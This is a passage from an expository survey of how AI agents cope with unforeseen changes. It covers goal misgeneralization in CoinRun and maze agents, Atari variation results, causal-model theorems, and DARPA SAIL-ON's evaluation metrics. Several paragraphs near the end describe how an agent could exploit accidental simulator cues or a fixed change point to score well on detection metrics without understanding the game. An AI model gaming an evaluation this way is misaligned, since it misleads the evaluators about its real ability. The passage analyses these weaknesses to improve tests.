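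Langley's strongest point is that real environments give researchers few opportunities to introduce novelty, so controlled experiments need simulators with adjustable settings. He proposes plotting an agent's performance over time, averaged over tens of trials, and marking when changes occur. The curve should be scalloped, falling after each novelty and rising as the agent recovers. This method requires changes that researchers can introduce at chosen times, which a test of whether a given state is novel does not provide.

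A generator still needs something like Boult and colleagues' distinctions to sort its output. Dannenhauer and colleagues look for changes with three properties:

- A change is relevant if it alters the expected performance of at least one policy.
- It is noticeable if some policy will almost always lead to observations that it would almost never have led to before.
- It is controllable if some policy does better in the new environment than the policy that was optimal in the old one.

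A change is controllable if it gives the old optimal policy positive regret. Relevance is a much weaker condition, because the change may affect only policies that no sensible agent would follow. Stronger gravity in CartPole is relevant because the pole falls sooner when an agent pushes at random, but it is hardly controllable if the old policy still works almost perfectly.

Dannenhauer and colleagues ran their generator on the problem of moving data through a network, and it produced 136 changes that affected a planning agent. A few made the test problems trivial, a good number made them easier, many had only a small effect, and a few made them slightly harder. The experiment tested only relevance. All changes in this domain are noticeable because the agent sees the whole state, and the researchers left controllability for later work. The distribution may be peculiar to this domain, but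 it suggests that random edits are an inefficient way to find harmful novelties. An experimenter who selects for harm will get more useful tests but will reintroduce some of the bias that random generation was meant to remove.

### Noticing what no hypothesis covers

The argument about closed worlds also applies to agents, because an agent can only consider explanations it can represent. Langley (2022) accepts this in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*. He argues that learning from limited experience requires an inductive bias, meaning a restriction on which models the learner considers or how it searches through them. He complains that some researchers have taken "open-world" to mean that nothing may constrain the problem, an inference he considers invalid and unrealistic.

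An agent with a limited set of hypotheses may be able to discover that all of them are wrong. *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty* (Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer, 2025) develops the mathematics of this idea. It replaces the separate spaces for the world, the observations and the agent with a single general kind of space, which a researcher can use as often as a problem requires. Novelty is always relative to a known set of hypotheses. A predictor compares its observations with each hypothesis in the set, and either verifies it, falsifies it or leaves it undetermined. If the predictor falsifies all of them, it has learned that the true process lies outside the set.

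For example, suppose an agent playing Monopoly considers only two hypotheses, two fair dice and three fair dice, and the simulator switches to four. A total of 13 or more rules out two dice, and a total of 19 or more rules out both hypotheses. With four dice, the chance of rolling at least 19 is 126/1,296, or about 9.7%, so the agent will need about 10 rolls on average to see such a total. Until then, it may well settle on three dice and play accordingly. It could reject both hypotheses sooner by using probabilities, since four dice average 14 per roll and three average only 10.5.

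A biased die never produces an impossible total, so the agent can only use probabilities to detect the bias. The agent has to decide in advance how unlikely a series of rolls must be before it rejects a hypothesis. Prijatelj and colleagues define sample complexity as the number of observations a predictor needs before it can verify one hypothesis or falsify them all to the chosen standard. They prove that a predictor can approximate the distribution of this number as closely as its computing resources allow, given a fixed, finite set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each.

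An agent with a closed set of hypotheses can't characterize a change outside that set, but it can sometimes detect one. This weakens the conclusion one might draw from Boult and colleagues' objection. After rolling a 19, the agent knows that its model of the dice is wrong but has no hypothesis to replace it. The theory provides no way to judge whether the error matters, because regret is not one of its basic elements. It also focuses on predictors whose outputs don't affect what they observe, which leaves out much of what makes an agent's problem difficult.

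Detection fails when a wrong hypothesis fits the observations as well as the right one. Prijatelj and colleagues call such hypotheses observationally equivalent. The corridor's mirrored display and swapped controls are an example. If the display is mirrored, an agent that considers swapped controls but not mirrored displays will find an explanation that fits all its readings and stop at the wrong cell.

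## Why does training on a fixed domain fail?

An agent in the corridor can confuse a mirrored display with swapped controls because both fit its readings. Training can leave a similar ambiguity between policies. If two policies earn the same reward in every training situation, the reward provides no basis for choosing between them, and their difference appears only when the domain changes.

### The argument and its premises

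Kejriwal and Thomas make the case against relying on default training in a single sentence. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. Nobody can know every situation in advance.
2. An agent that meets an unforeseen situation can't stop to retrain.
3. Training on the default version fits the agent to whatever held there, including things that a novelty can change.
4. So an agent that lacks a deeper understanding of the domain's general principles will probably fail on more advanced novelties.

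Step 3 is implicit in their text, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it, because default training might produce a policy that also happens to suit the changed domain.

They call this a "guiding hypothesis", and their paper contains no experiment that tests it. They also don't define "general principles" or say which novelties are "more advanced", which allows circular reasoning. If someone credits an agent with understanding the principles because it adapted, and calls a novelty advanced because agents failed on it, no result could count against the hypothesis.

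DARPA's call for proposals makes a related claim about the history of AI and identifies a different weakness in each approach. Expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists, were brittle and expensive to keep updating as the world changed. Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt old solutions to new problems, but in practice the systems retrieved similar cases without adapting them. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, required careful engineering before deployment. Deep learning was highly sensitive to changes that people can't perceive. AlphaGo Zero (for Go) and Libratus (for poker) generated huge amounts of training data, but always with the same inputs, outputs and rules.

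These are one-line judgments from a 2019 funding document, and the expert systems don't fit the hypothesis well, because they failed even though they contained explicit principles written by people who understood the domain. The official Monopoly rules are also, in one sense, a full statement of the game's principles, but they don't explain how to play with three dice. "General principles" must therefore include knowledge that still applies after the rules change, or some way of revising knowledge that doesn't.

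### Policies that training cannot tell apart

Suppose a flag marks the target in the corridor and stands in cell 7 throughout training. The policies "go to cell 7" and "go to the flag" then earn the same reward. If someone moves the flag to cell 2, only the second policy still reaches the target.

Many policies besides these two act optimally in training. With 11 cells, there are 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of the agent's position and the flag's position, and training contains only the 11 with the flag in cell 7. The agent has three actions (left, right and stop), so 3¹¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁵², policies act optimally in those 11 situations and differ only in the other 110. Only one of them is optimal wherever the flag is. Further training with the flag in cell 7 does not eliminate any of the others.

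This problem is called underdetermination, or underspecification. The policies earn the same reward in training, so the learning algorithm's inductive bias determines which one the network learns. A neural network usually learns a fairly simple policy, not a random one from the list, but both "go to cell 7" and "go to the flag" are simple. The designer may not know which one the network has learned until the flag moves.

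### Experiments with a moved coin

The best-known experiments on this problem use CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test whether agents could handle levels they had not seen before. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin, its only source of reward, while avoiding obstacles that kill it on contact. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels, which vary widely in difficulty but always have the coin at the far right.

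In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its capabilities in a changed environment but acts as if it were optimizing a different reward. An agent that gets stuck or runs into obstacles has a capability failure instead.

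They found similar behavior in three variations on maze games.

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with cheese | The cheese is in the upper right corner | The cheese is anywhere | Went to the upper right corner |
| Maze with a line | The reward is a yellow line | The maze holds a yellow gem and a red line | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 cases) |
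| Keys and chests | There are twice as many chests as keys | There are twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |

Choosing the yellow gem is not clearly a mistake. In training, the reward was a yellow line, and nothing indicated whether its color or its shape counted. The choice is wrong only if the designer meant the agent to seek lines.

In the game with keys and chests, agents are rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good strategy. When keys are plentiful, half of them are useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them. Some even tried to reach the pictures in a corner of the screen that show the keys they had already collected.

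Different parts of one agent can also learn different things from the same training. The CoinRun agents had an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. On 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest estimate just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases in which it got there. So the actor had learned roughly "move right" and the critic "be at the wall", although only the coin gave a reward in training.

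A raw score can make a failing agent look partly successful, because a randomly placed coin often lies on the agent's path. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the changed levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The standard agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better.

Saying that an agent pursues the wrong goal is an interpretation of its behavior, so Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. It compares how well the agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule with no goal. In a 20 × 20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and they consider the calculation impractical for large environments.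 For CoinRun, the goal "move right" remains a hypothesis that fits the agent's behavior well.

These agents trained on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was in the same place in all of them. The experiments show that varied training is not enough if it holds constant a feature that later changes. The agents were small networks by current standards, and the experiments didn't measure how often larger systems misgeneralize.

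### Easier games and lower scores

A sharp drop in performance might only mean that the changed task is harder. To rule this out, Blüml and colleagues designed many of their Atari variations to be easier than the original games.

In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle instead of the ball. In one variation, the opponent stays still while the ball travels toward the agent. A PPO agent went from 18 points ahead to 15 behind, though the change shouldn't affect a player who watches the ball. Maps of which parts of the screen influence the agent had not revealed the problem, because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that played properly.

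| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: the opponent stays still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Fishing Derby: fish on different sides | 32 → −90 | 41 → −98 | 34 → 27 |
| Boxing: the boxers switch positions | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Bowling: the player's position shifts | 34 → 36 | 67 → 63 | 45 → 39 |
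| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

In Kangaroo, the player is a mother who earns points for reaching her joey, collecting fruit and punching enemies. Removing the enemies should lower the score somewhat, but the fruit and the joey are still there, and the way to them is now safe. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents had learned to prioritize fighting over the rescue. This resembles the behavior of the CoinRun agents, though we can't tell from a score of zero whether an agent was competently pursuing a different goal or had stopped acting competently.

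People mostly improved on the 15 changed games that both they and the algorithms played. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its score in 10 of them, and the others did worse. The researchers picked variations on which most agents did badly and on which they expected people to do at least as well as before, so these figures don't show how often a change makes an agent fail. Every algorithm's average score also fell on their larger set of more than 30 variations, but IMPALA's stayed above the level of expert humans.

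The change can also come from an opponent. Holder and colleagues point out that strong Go programs lose to opponents who play in unfamiliar styles.

### Causal models as general principles

One precise definition of "general principles" is the causal relationships in a domain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned at least an approximate causal model.

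The environment is modeled as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. The network predicts what happens after an intervention, meaning an outside change to a variable, which correlations alone can't do. For example, smoke and a ringing fire alarm tend to occur together. Filling a room with smoke sets off the alarm, but switching off the alarm doesn't clear the smoke.

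The theorem covers "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing its value or adding a constant to it. A mixture applies one of several such interventions at random, with stated probabilities. Someone who knows an optimal policy for every possible mixture can reconstruct the causal network for all the variables that influence the agent's score. If the policies have a regret of at most δ, the reconstruction is approximate. Its errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

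An agent's choices can reveal its causal model. Suppose an agent can bet that a fire alarm will sound. The bet pays 1 if the alarm sounds and nothing otherwise, while declining pays 0.5. An observer wants to know p, the probability that smoke sets off the alarm. The observer tells the agent that someone will fill the room with smoke with probability q, and will otherwise disconnect the alarm. The agent then wins the bet with probability qp, so an optimal agent bets when qp is above 0.5. If the observer raises q step by step and the agent starts to bet at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. An agent that switches at the right point for every such offer must have the information that a causal model contains, whatever form that information takes inside the agent.

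The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its score. Betting and classification qualify. Monopoly and CoinRun do not, because each move changes the situation the agent faces next.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment, so that some changes call for different behavior.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred.
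- The variables include all common causes, although the agent needn't observe them all.
- The agent's goal stays the same.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions. For instance, a variable might affect only the spread of the scores and not their average, in which case it would never influence the best choice.

The theorem supports Kejriwal and Thomas's view that robust agents need to understand a domain's principles, and it describes those principles without reference to any particular novelty. But the proof requires good performance under every mixture of local interventions, so an agent that passed 50 tests in Monopoly could still lack a causal model. The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed, so it does not cover detecting or characterizing novelty.

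It also doesn't rule out that training on a default domain could produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that data on how two variables vary together generally do not reveal which causes the other. An agent that acts can learn more about causes than a passive observer, because its actions are interventions. For example, it can press a button and see what follows. But this helps only with things it can influence. A CoinRun agent can't move the coin, so however long it explores the default levels, it will never see the coin away from the end wall.

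### Langley's constraints

The expert systems failed partly because their knowledge was hard to revise, a problem the theorem does not cover. Langley asks what form an agent's knowledge should take so that the agent can revise it from little experience.

He argues that conventional training relies on the assumptions that the environment won't change in important ways and that the agent's expertise will stay accurate and appropriate. His example is a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest, where a spider's web may tangle a rotor, a large bird may attack, or humidity may short-circuit the camera controller.

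The drone gets too few examples of each to learn without a strong inductive bias. Its existing knowledge provides some, as long as the change affects only part of what it knows. For the rest, Langley considers cognitive architectures, which are general designs for intelligent systems that fix how memory and reasoning work. He finds most of them too permissive, because they constrain the form of an agent's knowledge but hardly its content. He proposes that an agent in a physical environment should have four kinds of long-term knowledge:

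- concepts, which define categories of objects and relations between them;
- maps, which describe places and how they are arranged;
- skills, which describe what the agent's own actions do under various conditions;
- processes, which describe how things change without the agent's involvement.

The agent uses this knowledge to predict what it will perceive. When a prediction fails badly enough, the agent generates revisions to its knowledge, evaluates them and adopts the best. If an updraft pushes the drone off course, the drone can look for a missing process or a faulty skill without changing its concepts of trees and birds.

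Here, "general principles" has a different meaning. It refers to assumptions about the kinds of things any physical environment contains, which can still hold when particular beliefs about the rainforest turn out to be wrong. But the drone can only make revisions that its four categories can express, and Langley offers no experiment showing that these four are the right ones. The categories also apply less naturally to Monopoly, where a new rule about auctions is neither a place nor a physical process.

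Langley adds that some changes may require new motives as well as new knowledge. A drone with a damaged rotor may no longer be able to complete parts of its mission, and he asks whether it should then value other things, as an injured runner might take up coaching. He recognizes that this makes evaluation difficult, because an agent that can rewrite its own standards might assign a high value to everything. He therefore suggests allowing only gradual changes.

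### Training on more than the default

One objection is that designers don't have to train an agent on the default version alone. They can generate many levels automatically, as in CoinRun, or use domain randomization, which means training in a simulator whose settings change at random. For example, they might vary the colors, weights and friction in a robot's simulator, hoping that the real world will resemble one more variation.

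This challenges the premise that training fits an agent to whatever was constant in the default domain, since designers can choose what that is. Good evidence for this challenge comes from Langosco and colleagues, who found that CoinRun agents became much more likely to go for the coin when only 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. Going by the later replication, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in about 59% of such levels, so it would lose only about 0.02 × 0.41, or 0.8%, of the available reward. Apparently, even such a small loss can be enough for training to favor going for the coin over ignoring it.

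Training on limited variation can also prepare an agent for a wider range. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that trained with coins placed randomly in the rightmost 20% of each level and could then cope with coins anywhere in the level. The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues needed more variation. When the cheese appeared in a small region near the upper right corner during training, they kept using the corner as a guide, and they stopped only when the region was quite large.

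Kejriwal and Thomas could reply that varied training only produces a wider default. If the flag in the corridor appears in cells 6, 7 and 8 during training, 88 of the 121 situations remain unseen, and 3⁸⁸ policies are still tied for best. The agent that coped with coins anywhere had an inductive bias that extended its policy correctly to unseen situations, which the training reward did not guarantee. More importantly, the experimenters moved the coin because they already knew that its position mattered. Randomizing everything that might change would require foreseeing every situation.

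This reply is strong against the claim that variation makes an agent safe from novelty in general, but weaker against the claim that variation can teach general principles. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent trained on enough interventions to do well under all of them must have learned a causal model, at least in the settings their theorem covers. Varied training may therefore give an agent the understanding that Kejriwal and Thomas consider necessary. Large pretrained models are even harder to reconcile with Kejriwal and Thomas's argument, because their training data cover far more than one domain.

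### Changes without probabilities

Domain randomization has a further limit, which its objective makes visible. If J_i(π) is the expected return of policy π in version i of the domain, and p_i is the probability that the simulator picks that version, then training looks for the policy that maximizes

J(π) = Σ p_i J_i(π).

Suppose a Monopoly agent trains on games with one to five dice, where each number of dice has a probability of 1/5. A board on which 20 properties turn green has a probability of zero in training, so the algorithm gives no weight to how the agent would play on it.

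Lehman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and the Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning leaves out uncertainty that nobody can quantify. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known probabilities from uncertainty without them. A casino can calculate its odds, but a company can't assign known probabilities to what its industry will look like in 30 years. Step 1 of the argument was that designers lack a complete list of possible changes. If Lehman and colleagues are right, designers also have no sound way to weigh the listed changes against the rest.

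Adding an extra version called "something else", with a probability of, say, 5%, doesn't meet this objection, because J_i can't be calculated for a version that nobody has described. Building in general caution also requires a guess about which changes are likely. For example, making the Monopoly agent hold more cash than it seems to need would help if the tax slots multiplied, but it would hurt if the agent needed to spend that cash on a valuable property that had been stretched over several slots.

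### Success without general principles

Some agents cope with a change without understanding it. The DQN agent's score at Star Gunner roughly quadrupled when the flying enemies stopped moving, and shifting the player in Bowling made little difference to any of the three agents. The CartPole agent kept its pole up under stronger gravity even though its simulations still used the old value. Holder and colleagues report that SAIL-ON also had some resilient agents.

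These cases count against the final step of the argument, that an agent without general principles will probably fail. A simple policy can survive a novelty without deeper understanding if it never relied on the assumption that the novelty breaks. For example, a Monopoly agent that buys every property it can afford would play the same way after most recolorings, though nobody would say it understands the game.

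Such resilience is hard to predict, though. The change that quadrupled the DQN agent's score at Star Gunner cut the PPO agent's by 86%, even though both had trained on the same game. A designer who can't tell beforehand which policies will keep working after a change has little reason to rely on any of them. A few resilient agents also don't refute Kejriwal and Thomas, who predict only that failure is probable, and only on more advanced novelties.

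That defense works only if "advanced" is defined independently of how agents perform. Otherwise, any novelty that a simple agent handles can be dismissed afterward as not advanced enough. A fair test would require choosing the novelties before anyone saw the results and keeping them secret from the agents' developers.

An agent that can't stop to retrain can still learn while it acts. The agent whose two keys swapped roles learned this way, but it needed about 300,000 steps. Learning that slowly is little help to an agent with only a few dozen games of Monopoly left to play, so the objection depends on agents that can adapt much faster.

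## How did DARPA's SAIL-ON program test agents on unseen novelties?

A fair test of whether agents can handle unforeseen changes requires novelties that the agents' developers haven't seen. In 2019, DARPA complained that researchers often created both the novelty and the system meant to cope with it. SAIL-ON had separate teams create the novelties and build the agents.

### Why the testers were separate

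Suppose a team tests its Monopoly agent with three dice and discovers that it works only with two. The team will fix this before publishing, so the published result will show only that the agent can handle a change its designers already knew about. Even without such fixes, a team that designs both the agent and the tests will probably think of the same possible changes for each. Holder and colleagues argue that such experiments misrepresent what agents can do in an open world and often lead to over-engineered systems that fail outside the laboratory.

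SAIL-ON had six evaluation teams, which built the test domains and the software that altered them, and ten design teams, which built the agents. A firewall between the groups kept the design teams from seeing the test novelties or the methods for generating them. Each agent also had to work in several domains, so a team couldn't succeed by tailoring its agent to one game.

The program's interactive domains were Monopoly, Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft and ViZDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom. In these, an agent acts and sees what happens. In the perceptual domains, image recognition and activity recognition, an agent only labels its inputs.

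DARPA planned an 18-month first phase and two more phases of 12 months each. The program held three major evaluations, and each added new types of novelty and more domains. By the end, every agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military domain. In the final phase, agents also had to report which type of novelty they had met.

The firewall hid individual novelties but not the kinds of novelty to expect. The working group that wrote the list of eight types included leaders of both agent teams and evaluation teams. GNOME's developers also published an example novelty generator and periodically released a few of the novelties they had used so that teams could improve before the next evaluation. Agent designers therefore knew that something would change and roughly what kinds of change were possible. This is easier to prepare for than a change nobody expects,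 so SAIL-ON's results may overstate how well the same agents would do outside a test.

### A Monopoly tournament

Pinto, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, describe the basic test, which they call a trial. The agent works through a series of instances, such as games or levels, and gets one attempt at each. In GNOME, a trial is a tournament of Monopoly games:

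1. The agent's developers train it on the default game before the tournament.
2. The agent plays several default games against three of GNOME's rule-based players.
3. At a point that the developers don't know, the simulator introduces a novelty without announcing it. All the remaining games contain that novelty.
4. Throughout the tournament, the evaluators record which games the agent wins and whether it reports that the world has changed.
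5. For comparison, a baseline agent goes through the same test.
6. The evaluators reset the agent, so that it forgets what it learned in the tournament, and run more tournaments with the change at different points.

In an example from Kejriwal and Thomas, an agent plays 40 games and the game changes at game 10, so the agent plays 9 default games and 31 changed ones. Their main measure is the win ratio, the fraction of games the agent wins. They calculate it for all the changed games and also for those near the end, when the agent has had time to adapt.

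A single tournament is a very noisy test. If an agent has a 45% chance of winning each changed game, its win ratio over 31 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The standard error is even larger for the last 10% of the changed games, which is only three games. To reduce it to 2 points, the evaluators would need about 20 tournaments for the overall ratio and more than 200 for the last three games. Kejriwal and Thomas always run several tournaments for each novelty and report standard errors.

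Their evaluation library contained about 45 to 50 novelties of varying expected difficulty. DARPA had said it preferred unpredictable generators to programs that select from a large set of prepared situations, and a library of this size is closer to the latter. However, GNOME can also make a novelty vary from game to game. For example, it can pick three, four or five dice at random at the start of each changed game, with probabilities that stay the same for the rest of the tournament. An agent has to learn that the number of dice varies, because if it sees three dice in one game and concludes that Monopoly now uses three, it will be wrong about two-thirds of the remaining games, on average.

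Kejriwal and Thomas wanted to measure how well agents play after a change, not whether the agents' software can read an unfamiliar value. They therefore designed the simulator to minimize crashes, and usually ran each agent before the formal evaluation to check that it worked. This makes sense for studying adaptation, but it leaves out software crashes, which are one way an unexpected change can make a deployed system fail.

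### The military domain

The military domain uses a simulated air mission, which Chadwick and colleagues call Scenario Zero, in which an AI-controlled jet must destroy an ammunition store defended by missile launchers. A trial is a "campaign" of consecutive battles, and the novelty appears after a certain number of them. In their main example, the launchers' range increases, and an agent that can't recognize novelty keeps sending jets on the same mission and losing them.

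| Outcome of the battle | Score |
|---|---|
| The jet destroys the store within the time limit, with no friendly losses | 1 |
| The jet aborts within the time limit, with no friendly losses | 0.5 |
| The mission fails through friendly losses or lack of time | 0 |

The half point for turning back rewards an agent for recognizing that it can't handle a situation, which the win ratio in Monopoly doesn't do. But an agent that always turned back would score 0.5 in every battle. Chadwick and colleagues treat an aborted mission as a sign that the agent detected the novelty and understood it well enough to justify giving up. That inference is risky because a jet might turn back for an unrelated reason. Comparing how often the agent aborts before and after the novelty appears would help show whether the novelty caused it to turn back.

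### Measuring detection

Pinto and colleagues show that it can be badly misleading to score detection by asking the agent after every instance whether the world has changed and counting its correct answers. Suppose a trial has 10 default levels followed by 100 changed ones. An agent that always answers that the world has changed is right 91% of the time without detecting anything.

One experiment tested two agents on 18 novelties in Angry Birds. Each novelty had 50 trials, and each trial had 10 to 20 default levels and 100 changed levels. On one novelty, Agent A had an accuracy of 16% but did not correctly detect the change in any trial. On another, Agent B had an accuracy of 14%, but it correctly detected the change in 54% of trials and never raised a false alarm. Its accuracy was low because it took about 53 levels on average to detect the change.

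SAIL-ON therefore scored whole trials, using three detection metrics:

- CDT is the fraction of correctly detected trials, in which the agent raises no alarm before the change and at least one after it.
- FP is the fraction of trials with at least one false alarm before the change.
- FN-CDT is the average number of changed instances that pass before the agent raises the alarm. It covers only the correctly detected trials.

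For example, suppose an agent plays five Monopoly tournaments, each with a change at game 10.

| Tournament | First alarm | Result | Changed games before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Game 12 | Correct | 2 |
| 2 | Game 14 | Correct | 4 |
| 3 | Game 16 | Correct | 6 |
| 4 | None | Missed | – |
| 5 | Game 7 | False alarm | – |

The agent's CDT is 3/5 = 0.6, its FP is 1/5 = 0.2, and its FN-CDT is (2 + 4 + 6)/3 = 4 games. In the remaining fifth of the trials, the agent missed the change. These numbers are only informative together. If the agent had also missed the change in tournament 3, its FN-CDT would have improved from 4 to 3, because the average would no longer include its slowest detection.

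An agent could do well on all three measures without looking at the game. In the Angry Birds experiment, the change always came after 10 to 20 levels. A program that always reported a change at level 21 would have a CDT of 1 and no false alarms. If all lengths from 10 to 20 were equally common, it would miss an average of only 5 changed levels before reporting the change. Pinto and colleagues report two novelties that Agent B detected correctly in every trial, after averages of 4.3 and 8.3 levels, so the program would have been about as fast. Evaluators can prevent this by hiding the range of possible change points or by including trials in which nothing changes.

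### Measuring recovery

The program's reaction metrics compare the agent with the baseline. Novelty reaction performance (NRP) divides the agent's performance after the change by the baseline's performance before it:

NRP = P(agent, after) / P(baseline, before)

Performance task improvement (PTI) compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, after)]

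Suppose the baseline wins 60% of its games before the change. After the change, the baseline wins 30% and the agent wins 45%. NRP is then 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, so the agent does three-quarters as well as the baseline did in the default game. PTI is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.30) = 0.60. A PTI of 0.5 would mean that the agent and the baseline did equally well after the change.

The program used both NRP and PTI because NRP depends on whether the change makes the task easier or harder. If a novelty makes a game almost unwinnable, even the best possible agent will have a low NRP. Pinto and colleagues call this a "hazard" novelty and the opposite a "bonus" novelty. PTI accounts for this difference in difficulty because both agents face the same changed task, but it also has weaknesses, as some invented cases show.

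| Case | Baseline before | Baseline after | Agent after | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 60% | 30% | 45% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| The baseline collapses | 60% | 0% | 1% | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Both nearly collapse | 60% | 2% | 3% | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| The change is harmless | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| The agent was stronger to begin with | 60% | 30% | 40% | 0.67 | 0.57 |

If the baseline falls to zero, any agent that ever wins gets a perfect PTI, whether it wins 1% of its games or all of them. You can see the problem in the NRP of 0.02, but a report that gave only PTI could be very misleading.

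The last case is harder to spot because neither formula includes the agent's own performance before the change. Suppose the agent won 80% of its default games, so that the change halved both agents' win ratios. The agent adapted no better than the baseline, but its PTI is above 0.5 because it was already the better player. GNOME's evaluations had also reported the percentage change in the agent's own win ratio, which would be −50% here.

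The program also calculated PTI separately for the first and last 10% of the changed instances, which can help identify learning. If both agents win 30% of the games just after the change, the initial PTI is 0.50. If the agent wins 54% by the end and the baseline still wins 30%, the final PTI is 0.64. PTI would not rise this way for an agent that was stronger from the start but did not learn.

Both formulas also assume that scores can't be negative. They can be in some Atari games, such as Fishing Derby, where PTI would be undefined if an agent scored 10 and the baseline scored −10.

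Readers who compare results from different years should check which version of NRP each result uses. Pinto and colleagues originally defined it as P(agent, after) / [P(agent, after) + P(baseline, before)]. Under that definition, the agent in the first example would score 0.43 instead of 0.75, and an agent that matched the baseline's performance before the novelty would score 0.5 instead of 1.

### What the program learned

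Holder and colleagues summarize the program's lessons in their retrospective. One of the four authors managed the program and another led an agent team, so the lessons come from people who saw all the results. But the retrospective doesn't give the scores behind the lessons, so readers can't check them.

An agent can detect a novelty accurately and still fail to cope with it. In Pinto and colleagues' experiment, both Angry Birds agents were good at detecting a hazard novelty. Agent A detected it correctly in 84% of trials, after an average of 8.8 levels, and Agent B detected it in every trial, after an average of 8.3 levels. Yet Agent A scored nothing on the changed levels, while Agent B did nearly three times as well as the baseline by the end.

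Agent B's results also suggest that it didn't need to detect the novelty to perform well. The agent did about as well in the first ten changed levels as in the last ten, even though, on average, it raised the alarm only after most of the first ten. So its advantage over the baseline probably came from resilience, or from some adjustment that didn't depend on the alarm. Holder and colleagues likewise conclude that agents can perform robustly through a mix of adaptation and resilience.

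Trying to detect a novelty can still lower an agent's performance. A Monopoly agent that makes odd trades to find out how the rules have changed may lose games it could have won by playing normally. With only 31 changed games in a tournament, it can't run many such experiments without hurting its results.

The program also found that characterization did not significantly improve adaptation, though several teams had developed methods for it. This is possibly because the program asked agents to characterize novelties in terms of its eight types. Knowing that a novelty is an "interaction" narrows the possibilities, but a chess agent would still not know that capturing a piece now means losing one of its own. A more specific description, such as "there are now three dice", would be more useful. The result therefore doesn't necessarily mean that agents gain nothing from working out what has changed.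 An agent might also learn enough to play well without being able to express what it has learned in the program's terms.

Interactive and perceptual domains turned out to be fundamentally different. An agent playing Monopoly or Angry Birds gets feedback as it acts, and can choose actions to test whether something has changed. An image classifier can't tell from an image alone whether it chose the right label, so it needs outside feedback, which it can get by requesting the correct labels for a few unfamiliar images. Success in one kind of domain is therefore weak evidence that the same methods would work in the other, and an average over both could hide the difference.

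### Secrecy and good faith

Holder and colleagues acknowledge that hiding the novelties makes results hard for peer reviewers to verify, but they consider hiding them essential for building open-world agents. A reviewer who can't see a novelty can't rerun the test or judge whether the novelty was fair or trivial.

Evaluators can reduce this conflict by publishing the novelties after the test, as GNOME's developers did with small sets. But published novelties are no longer unseen, so evaluators need new ones for the next round. If agents then score higher, it might only be because the new novelties were easier. Evaluators could rule this out by running old and new agents on the same unseen set.

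The tests also depended on teams acting in good faith. Kejriwal and Thomas expected teams to rely only on their agent's existing model of the game and on information that any player could observe, and not to exploit accidental cues in the simulator. For example, an agent might report a novelty before anyone has rolled the dice because the simulator's data now contain an extra field. The program's metrics would count this as a correct detection, but it would not show whether the agent understood Monopoly.

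Asking developers not to cheat may not be enough, because a neural network could learn to depend on such a cue without its developers intending it or knowing about it. Testing each agent in several domains offers some protection, since a cue in one simulator is unlikely to exist in another, but an agent can still learn a different cue in each domain.

### Predicting difficulty

An agent's score on a hidden novelty is hard to interpret without a way to measure the novelty's difficulty in advance. A low score could mean that the agent adapts poorly or that the evaluators chose a very hard change. The baseline helps, but it measures how much the change hurts one agent, not how hard the change is to recover from.

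Doctor and colleagues approached the problem through the complexity of whole domains. They use "complexity" for the space of possibilities in a domain, and "difficulty" for the challenge that a specific novelty poses within that space. They divide complexity into two parts:

- Intrinsic complexity does not depend on the agent. It covers the contents of the environment and the possible ways of completing the task.
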